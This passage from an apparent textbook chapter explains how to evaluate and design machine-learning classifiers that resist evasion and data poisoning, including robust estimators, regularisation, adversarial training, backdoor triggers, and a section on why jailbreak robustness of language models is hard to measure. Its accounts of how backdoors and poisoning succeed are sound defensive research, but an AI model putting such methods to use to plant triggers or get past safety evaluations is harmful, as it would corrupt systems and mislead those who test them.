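*Auto-ART* describes a benchmark by Dai and colleagues that combined nine attacks at 20 strengths. Average robustness had improved, but each tested model was less accurate than random guessing against the attack that worked best on it. This is possible because an attacker can look for inputs the classifier gets wrong, whereas a random guess is sometimes right whatever the attacker does.

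Overall accuracy can also hide a class that the classifier never gets right, a failure that separate results for each class reveal. In the data that Raj and colleagues used, 5 of 1,231,411 records are ARP spoofing, a way of impersonating another device on a network. A detector that missed all five would lose just 0.0004 percentage points of accuracy.

Testing a model at a single attack budget doesn't show how it performs at other budgets. All ten ImageNet models that Scionis and colleagues tested moved by at least two places in AutoAttack's maximum-norm ranking as the budget varied. Reporting only the area under the curve of performance against budget can also hide the budgets at which a model is weak, so publishing the whole curve is safer.

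### What a report has to state

A robust accuracy of 52% is hard to interpret without a description of the attacker and the tests. For example, a researcher could report that a classifier gets 940 of 1,000 test images right without an attack, and at most 520 right when an attacker knows the weights and the defence and can change each colour value by up to 8/255. The report would also explain that an image counts as lost if any of four different attacks succeeds, and that each attack ran for 1,000 steps, with no change in the results when it ran for 2,000.

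That statement gives the attacker's goal, knowledge and limits, the accuracy without an attack, the effort spent and a sign that the search had finished. The words "at most" are needed because a better attack could lower the figure. Carlini and colleagues also ask for the settings of each attack and a curve of accuracy against budget. If a defence can refuse to classify suspicious inputs, the report should also show how many ordinary inputs it refuses, because a classifier could look robust by rejecting nearly everything. For poisoning, a reader also needs the number and share of poisoned examples, the number of training runs and how the experimenters chose their targets.

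Comparisons with earlier defences should use the lowest accuracy anyone has since measured. If a paper claimed 99% and a later attack reduced it to 80%, new defences should be compared with the 80% figure. Publishing the code and the trained model makes such corrections much easier. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR defences as evaluating them. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues estimated that only one paper re-evaluated existing defences for every ten that proposed new ones.

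### Why language models are harder to measure

These requirements assume that everyone agrees on what counts as a successful attack. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that there is often no such agreement for language models, and that their security is harder to define, achieve and evaluate than that of image classifiers.

An image classifier fails when it gives the wrong label, but a language model fails when it produces something harmful, and "harmful" has no formal definition. Limiting attackers to small-norm changes makes sense for images, because replacing a cat with a dog is not an attack. Prompts have no such natural limit, since a model should not give bomb-making instructions however long or strange the prompt is. Searching for the worst prompt is also harder, because text changes in discrete steps and gradients don't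 guide the search well. Rando and colleagues report that people still found better attacks than automated methods did, so a failed automated search is even weaker evidence of safety than it is for images.

Evaluators often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, which can make a system look more or less vulnerable than it is. Some judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. A defence that filters answers with a model similar to the judge may get a nearly perfect score because both miss the same harmful answers. Companies also update their models without notice, so another team may be unable to repeat the test.

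Measuring the effect of poisoning properly requires a clean model for comparison, but for the largest models a single training run can cost millions of dollars.

Rando and colleagues discuss several objections, including that the field should expect slower progress now that it has moved from toy problems to real ones. Another objection is that newer models are clearly harder to attack. The researchers accept that this may be true on average, but say that the worst case has barely improved and that most models still produce harmful output under attack.

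Their argument applies best to open-ended behaviour. Sun and colleagues' detectors are language models too, but they give a yes-or-no answer about a known flaw, so a missed detection is easy to count. Souly and colleagues could measure their backdoor because its only effect was to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Rando and colleagues recommend more work on such narrow problems when the aim is scientific understanding. They still see value in demonstrating attacks on vaguer problems when the potential harm is clear and immediate.

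## How do the measures guide the design of a more secure classifier?

Each measure of exposure depends on something a designer can change, such as the learner's estimator or the spread of its weights. These changes reduce accuracy on clean data or increase computing time, and a change that stops one attacker can help another.

### Accepting some error to limit the pull of bad data

A designer can reduce the robustness component, the error due to corrupted training data, by replacing means with medians or other estimators whose influence functions have a small upper bound. This increases the estimation component, because these estimators are less precise on clean data.

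Suppose a learner estimates the centre of a class from 1,000 measurements with a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker controls 1% of them. The table gives the approximate expected squared error, which is the variance of the estimate plus the square of the shift that the poison causes.

| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| No poison | 0.0010 | 0.0016 |
| Poison 10 standard deviations out | 0.0110 | 0.0017 |
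| Poison 1 standard deviation out | 0.0011 | 0.0017 |

The median is much better against distant poison. But if the attacker can place points no more than one standard deviation out, the mean is better with or without an attack. A designer therefore needs to know the attacker's constraint set before choosing the estimator. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) mentions a network traffic detector whose designers made it more secure against poisoning by using a robust version of principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most.

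In the earlier spam example, approximation, estimation and robustness contributed 1, 1 and 9 percentage points of excess error. Suppose a more robust learner raises estimation error to 2 points and cuts robustness error to 4. Total excess error then falls from 11 points to 7 under attack but rises from 2 to 3 without one. If the probability of an attack is $p$, the expected excess error is $2 + 9p$ for the original learner and $3 + 4p$ for the robust one, so the robust learner has the lower expected excess error when $p$ exceeds 20%.

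A more flexible type of classifier reduces the approximation component, but it usually needs more data and can fit poisoned data more easily, as Cinà and colleagues found with backdoors. Stronger regularisation has the opposite effects, so no setting minimises all three components at once.

### Regularisation is protection against a particular attacker

For evasion, the recommended change follows from the dual-norm formula. If an attacker can move each input by up to $\epsilon$, the margin of a linear classifier falls by at most $\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_*$. A designer who expects this attacker can minimise the worst-case hinge loss in place of the ordinary one:

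$$\sum_i \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\epsilon} \max\big(0,\, 1 - y_i(w\cdot(x_i+\delta_i) - t)\big) = \sum_i \max\big(0,\, 1 - m_i + \epsilon\lVert w\rVert_*\big)$$

where $m_i$ is the margin of the unaltered example. The search for the worst change has disappeared, and what remains is a penalty on the dual norm of the weights. It sits inside the hinge, so it doesn't apply to examples whose margin is so large that the attacker cannot bring it below 1.

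Ordinary regularisation adds its penalty outside the hinge, once for the whole training set. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, identified the attacker for whom that is exactly right. This attacker has one budget $c$ for the total movement of all the examples, $\sum_i \lVert\delta_i\rVert \le c$, and the worst total loss is

$$\sum_i \max(0,\, 1 - m_i) + c\,\lVert w\rVert_*$$

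Moving any example by one unit adds at most $\lVert w\rVert_*$ to the total loss, so the attacker can add at most $c\lVert w\rVert_*$. The attacker can reach this maximum by moving one misclassified example by the full budget, because its hinge loss rises throughout the move. The theorem assumes that no linear classifier separates the two classes, which guarantees that a misclassified example exists.

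Take the weights $(3, 4)$, whose Euclidean norm is 5, and four training examples with margins of 3, 1.2, 0.5 and −1.

| What the attacker can do | Worst total hinge loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5 |
| Move each example by up to 0.1 | 3.8 |
| Move the examples by 0.4 in total | 4.5 |
| Move each example by up to 0.4 | 8.3 |

Earlier work on robust classifiers gave the attacker a separate budget for each example, as in the second and fourth rows. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor object that this is too pessimistic because it assumes every example is disturbed in the worst way at once. Their objection is reasonable for noise, but an evasion attacker can alter every input they send, so separate budgets model evasion better. A shared budget also allows less average movement per example as the training set grows. With $c = 10$, the average is 0.01 for 1,000 examples but only 0.0001 for 100,000.

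The choice of penalty also implies a norm for measuring the attacker's changes. Penalising the largest absolute weight protects against attackers limited by the total size of their changes, and penalising the sum of absolute weights protects against attackers who can change every feature slightly. The standard SVM penalises the squared Euclidean length of the weights. With a suitable penalty strength, this gives the same classifiers as penalising the unsquared length, so it corresponds to an attacker whose changes are measured by Euclidean length.

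*Understanding Adversarial Training* (2015) reviews similar results for regression. For example, a form of LASSO is optimal against an attacker who can shift each feature's list of training values by a limited Euclidean distance. This is consistent with the earlier experiments in which poisoned PDF files badly damaged LASSO, because the attacker in those experiments added new files instead of shifting the existing ones.

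### Even weights in a malware detector

Malware authors usually prefer to change few features, so the theory recommends limiting the largest weight. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* applied this to Drebin, a linear SVM that detects malicious Android apps from features such as permissions, system calls and web addresses, each either present or absent. The modified learner minimises the usual SVM objective, but no weight may leave a fixed range:

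$$\min_{w,t}\; \tfrac12\lVert w\rVert_2^2 + C\sum_i \max(0,\, 1 - m_i) \quad\text{with}\quad w^{\text{low}} \le w_k \le w^{\text{high}}$$

Here $C$ sets how heavily training errors are penalised. The researchers chose the range by maximising $A + \lambda S$. $A$ was the share of malware detected with false alarms on 1% of harmless apps. $S$ was the same detection rate under attack, averaged over increasing numbers of changed features, so it summarises the security evaluation curve. They set $\lambda$ to 0.01, so security mattered mainly in choosing between settings that did about equally well on unaltered apps.

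The experiment used 30,000 training apps with 10,000 features and was repeated ten times. An attacker who knew the weights could cut the plain SVM's detection rate to 60% by changing two features, but had to change 15 to do the same to the even-weight SVM. The largest weight averaged 2.5 in the plain SVM and 0.5 in the even-weight one, so a single change could lower the score by at most a fifth as much. Without an attack, the even-weight SVM had a slightly lower detection rate than the plain one.

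The researchers also tried using only features from the manifest, the file in which an app declares its permissions and components, because attackers cannot remove these without breaking the app. This version detected much less malware even without an attack. They also found that, after enough changes, malware that imitated harmless apps had nearly the same features as those apps. No choice of weights can overcome this, so the remedy would have to be better features.

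The figure of 15 counts changes to the feature list, but an attacker has to change an actual app. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) attacked both kinds of SVM with working apps. Evading the even-weight classifier still required altering more features, but the changes to the apps were about the same for both. The paper concludes that counting features had overestimated the benefit. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (Berger, 2022) retrained Android malware classifiers on altered feature lists and found that this did little or nothing against altered apps. Retraining on one kind of altered app sometimes helped against other kinds, so designers should simulate attacks on the real objects where they can.

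### Choosing features that are costly to change

A designer can also decide which features the classifier sees. Ordinary feature selection looks only at accuracy, and *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* notes that it can make evasion easier, since a classifier with fewer features may give an attacker fewer things to change. Its alternative is to choose the set of $m$ features $\theta$ that maximises

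$$G(\theta) + \lambda S(\theta)$$

where $G$ is the estimated performance on unaltered data and $S$ is the average minimal adversarial cost of a malicious input.

Suppose a classifier using one set of features has 97% accuracy and takes two changes to evade on average, while one using another set has 95% accuracy and takes six. The method divides $S$ by its largest value, which gives 0.33 and 1. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the scores are 1.003 and 1.05, so the method picks the second set. With $\lambda = 0.01$, they are 0.973 and 0.96, so it picks the first. The scores tie at $\lambda = 0.03$, where four extra changes make up for a loss of 2 points of accuracy.

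The method builds the set one feature at a time, either adding the best remaining feature or removing the worst. At each step, it trains and attacks a classifier for every candidate. Choosing 100 features out of 1,000 by addition means testing $1{,}000 + 999 + \dots + 901 = 95{,}050$ sets, each with several rounds of cross-validation.

The accuracy of the estimate of $S$ also depends on how well the simulated attack works. For curved boundaries, the attack follows the gradient and can get stuck in a flat region while the classifier still flags the input. The method therefore runs the search from both the malicious input and the nearest harmless one, and keeps the evasion closer to the malicious input. If both searches do badly, the selection may favour features that merely make the simulated attack fail.

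### Training on attacked inputs

No formula gives the worst change to a neural network's input, so adversarial training searches for it with an attack during training. Before each update, it alters the current batch of images to raise the network's loss, then trains on the altered images. If the attack takes $K$ steps, each update needs about $K+1$ passes through the network instead of one.

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, used five attack steps for photographs, so training takes about six times as much computation, and ten for handwritten digits, so it takes about eleven times as much. The table gives their networks' accuracies in per cent.

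| Data set | Unaltered images, ordinary training | Unaltered images, adversarial training | Attacked images, ordinary training | Attacked images, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1 | 98.8 | 0 | 93.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0 | 79.3 | 0 | 48.9 |
| ImageNet | 72.4 | 55.5 | 0.1 | 18.4 |

Some images in the training sets were poisoned but correctly labeled, so they probably had little effect on these figures. Making the classifier more secure barely reduced accuracy on MNIST but reduced it by 17 points on ImageNet. These 2020 results are well below the 71% accuracy under attack that Salvatore and colleagues report for a later CIFAR-10 model.

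The accuracy lost to adversarial training also depends on the perturbation size that the designer trains for. In CIFAR-10 experiments from *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022), ordinary training gave an accuracy of about 94%. Adversarial training gave 87% when each colour value could change by 4/255, about 80% at 12/255 and about 70% at 16/255.

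### Giving poison less room

Shrinking the constraint set or moving the classes further apart should make a classifier less vulnerable to indiscriminate poisoning, according to the ratios that Suya and colleagues computed. They tested the first idea on the Enron spam data by adding an outlier filter of the kind that Steinhardt and colleagues studied.

| | Clean error | Error with 3% poison | Sep/Size | Sep/SD |
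|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 2.9% | 34.8% | 0.01 | 1.18 |
| Filter | 3.2% | 28.8% | 0.11 | 1.18 |

The filter raised clean error by 0.3 percentage points and lowered error under attack by 6 points. That is a small gain, given that the filter raised the ratio of separability to constraint size elevenfold. The same amount of poison raised error by 25.6 points for the filtered Enron classifier but only 6.6 points for MNIST 4–9, which has a ratio of 0.14. The filter probably helped so little because it did not improve the other ratio, Sep/SD, which is 4.44 for MNIST 4–9. The two kinds of email still overlap so much that an attacker doesn't need extreme points.

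Suya and colleagues changed the features to raise separability. They trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships in CIFAR-10, using features from a small network (LeNet) and from a ResNet-18 saved at several stages of its training. The attacker could place poison anywhere within the range of clean values for each feature. Better networks raised both ratios and reduced the damage, and the correlation between the damage and each ratio was −0.98. The conclusion was similar when the networks' training data contained no trucks or ships, as is usual when someone downloads a pretrained network.

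This improvement takes the designer little work if a good network is already available. However, it depends on nobody having poisoned that network, and the evidence comes from a single pair of classes.

### Learners that need less data

A different way to make a classifier more secure is to reduce the number of clean examples that the learner needs. Under the lethal dose conjecture, halving that number should double the poison that the best defence can tolerate. Wang and colleagues tested this with partition-and-vote, whose base classifiers each have to learn from a small part of the data. They used stronger data augmentation, training on altered copies of the images as well as the originals.

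On CIFAR-10, the augmented learner matched the original learner's accuracy with half as much data. On GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, it needed only a quarter to a third as much. A defender can therefore divide the training set into more parts without making the base classifiers worse. In the earlier example with 50 classifiers, 35 votes for "cat" and 10 for "dog" certified the prediction against 12 changes. With 100 equally good classifiers, the votes would be about 70 and 20, and the certificate would cover 24 or 25 changes, depending on how the owner breaks ties. In the experiments, the defence tolerated roughly twice as many changes on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on GTSRB, at similar certified accuracy.

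Accuracy did not fall, but training took longer. The original learner made 200 passes through its data, and the augmented one made 600 on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on GTSRB. The parts together always contain the whole training set, so the augmented learner needed three to five times as much computation. Each prediction also requires more networks to vote. Wang and colleagues changed the learning rate and batch size at the same time, so augmentation may not account for the whole gain.

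Wang and colleagues also improved the base classifiers by choosing features by hand. A rival defence, which classifies an image by its nearest training images, had tolerated much more poison than partition-and-vote when the required accuracy was low. It compared images by the directions of their edges instead of by their pixels. When Wang and colleagues used the same edge features in their base classifiers, partition-and-vote became about as robust. The rival's advantage had therefore come from these features, which require little training data.

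### Does protection against evasion invite poisoning?

Most of these changes address one kind of attack, but a defence against evasion can affect how easily a network learns a backdoor. Weng, Lee and Wu put a small patch on 5% of the training images. These images all came from the class that the attacker wanted the network to predict, so every label stayed correct. They then counted how often the patch made the network give that label to other test images.

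| Data set | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 17.2% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 3.9% | 65.4% |

A training method that provides certificates against evasion had the same side effect, raising the success rate on MNIST from 36.3% to 92.4%. Weng, Lee and Wu explain that adversarial training makes a network rely on features that small changes cannot erase, such as a conspicuous patch that always comes with the same label.

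The NeurIPS meta-review of the paper (2020) questioned whether "trade-off" was the right description. Its narrower interpretation was that robust networks rely on different features from ordinary ones, which makes them more likely to learn triggers that agree with the labels.

In other experiments, adversarial training made backdoors less effective. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), a backdoor in MNIST classifiers worked every time after ordinary training and at most 5% of the time after adversarial training. Gao and colleagues found that the result depends on the type and size of the changes used in training. When the backdoor was a patch on correctly labelled images, as in Weng, Lee and Wu's attack, training against changes to colour values made it more effective for changes of up to about 12/255. At 16/255 the backdoor almost stopped working, but accuracy fell to about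 70%.

Training against small shifts in the positions of pixels worked much better, probably because such shifts distort the patch. It reduced the patch's success rate from 100% to 3%, and the classifier was 84% accurate. Training on random shifts that reduced accuracy by the same amount left the success rate at 45%, so searching for the worst shift was important. Training on shifted pixels did not stop a trigger blended faintly into the whole image, but training against colour changes of 4/255 reduced that trigger's success rate from 98% to 5%.

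A designer doesn't know which trigger an attacker will choose, so Gao and colleagues combined the two kinds of training. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the combination reduced the attacks' average success rate from 97% to 2%, but it also reduced average accuracy from 94% to 82%.

The labels may explain part of the disagreement. If a poisoned image has the wrong label and looks almost like a clean one, adversarial training pushes the network to treat the two alike, which makes the wrong label hard to learn. If the label is correct, this pressure doesn't keep the network from learning the trigger. But in Gao and colleagues' first experiments, the whole-image triggers came with wrong labels and the patches with correct ones, so those tests can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of the trigger's shape.

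The success of poisoning without a trigger can depend heavily on what the attacker knows about the learner's training. In *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023) altered 4% of the CIFAR-10 training images by up to 16/255 to make a network mislabel one chosen image. An existing attack designed for ordinary training succeeded 95% of the time against ordinary training but never against adversarial training. When the attacker knew about the adversarial training and prepared the poison on a similarly trained network, the attack succeeded 62.5% of the time. However, the learner had trained against changes of only 2/255, much smaller than the attacker's, and the new poison never worked on the unaltered target image when the victim used a different network design.

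Longer training made the network more vulnerable. With one poisoned training set, the attack never succeeded against networks trained for 40 passes through the data and always succeeded against those trained for 80. By 80 passes, the network had begun to overfit, and its accuracy on attacked test images was falling. Stopping earlier would have improved security against both poisoning and evasion, and saved computation.

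Adversarial training can also make a backdoor easier to remove. Weng, Lee and Wu tested a defence that reconstructs the likely trigger and retrains the network to ignore it. When the trigger was a complicated watermark on CIFAR-10 images, the defence reduced the attack's success rate to 39.3% in an ordinary network and 1.2% in an adversarially trained one. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the poisoned examples were wrongly labelled for the ordinary network and correctly labelled for the adversarially trained one.

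Some triggers work without any poisoning. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) searched for such triggers in five adversarially trained ImageNet networks. They were less of a problem in the most strongly trained network, but the problem did not shrink steadily as training got stronger. With one search method, the trigger success rate was 20% on a network trained against Euclidean changes of length 1, but 60% on one trained against changes of length 3.

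Evasion defences don't always increase exposure to poisoning, but a designer who adds one should measure that exposure again, using triggers of several shapes and both correct and wrong labels.

### Choosing between three spam filters

Suppose a mail provider has to choose among an ordinary linear filter, one trained to have even weights, and one that uses partition-and-vote. All figures in this table are invented.

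| | Ordinary | Even weights | Partition-and-vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on clean mail | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| Spam let through after 2 changed words | 20% | 6% | 22% |
| Spam let through after 5 changed words | 60% | 18% | 55% |
| Spam let through after 10 changed words | 85% | 55% | 80% |
| Error on clean mail after 1% poisoning | 12% or more | 25% or more | 6% or less |

The first attacker is a spammer who knows the weights and can change up to five words per message. Only the provider's staff label the mail, so the spammer cannot influence training and the poisoning row is irrelevant. The even-weight filter has the lowest evasion curve, but it makes more mistakes on clean mail than the ordinary filter. If a share $p$ of all mail comes from such spammers, the overall error in per cent is $2(1-p) + 60p$ for the ordinary filter and $3(1-p) + 18p$ for the even-weight filter. The even-weight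 filter is better when $p$ exceeds 1/43, or about 2.3%.

The second attacker is a competitor who wants the filter to fail in general. This attacker can plant 1% of the training data through user reports but does not disguise any messages. The partition-and-vote filter has the lowest error under this attack. The comparison is reliable because that filter's 6% error is a proved upper limit, while the other two filters' figures come from attacks that might be improved. The evasion figures all come from attacks, so a better attack could still change the choice of filter for the first attacker.

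Let $q$ be the probability that the competitor attacks. The expected error in per cent is at least $2 + 10q$ for the ordinary filter and at most $5 + q$ for partition-and-vote, so partition-and-vote is certain to have the lower expected error if $q$ is above one third. At a lower probability, the ordinary filter may have the lower expected error. Even then, a provider that cannot accept an error rate above 10% should choose partition-and-vote, because the ordinary filter is known to exceed that limit under attack.

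If the provider expects both attackers at once, the table isn't enough to choose a filter. Poisoned training data can tilt a filter's boundary so that an attacker can evade it by changing fewer words, even when the error on clean mail hardly changes. The provider would have to poison each filter's training data and then measure its evasion curve again.
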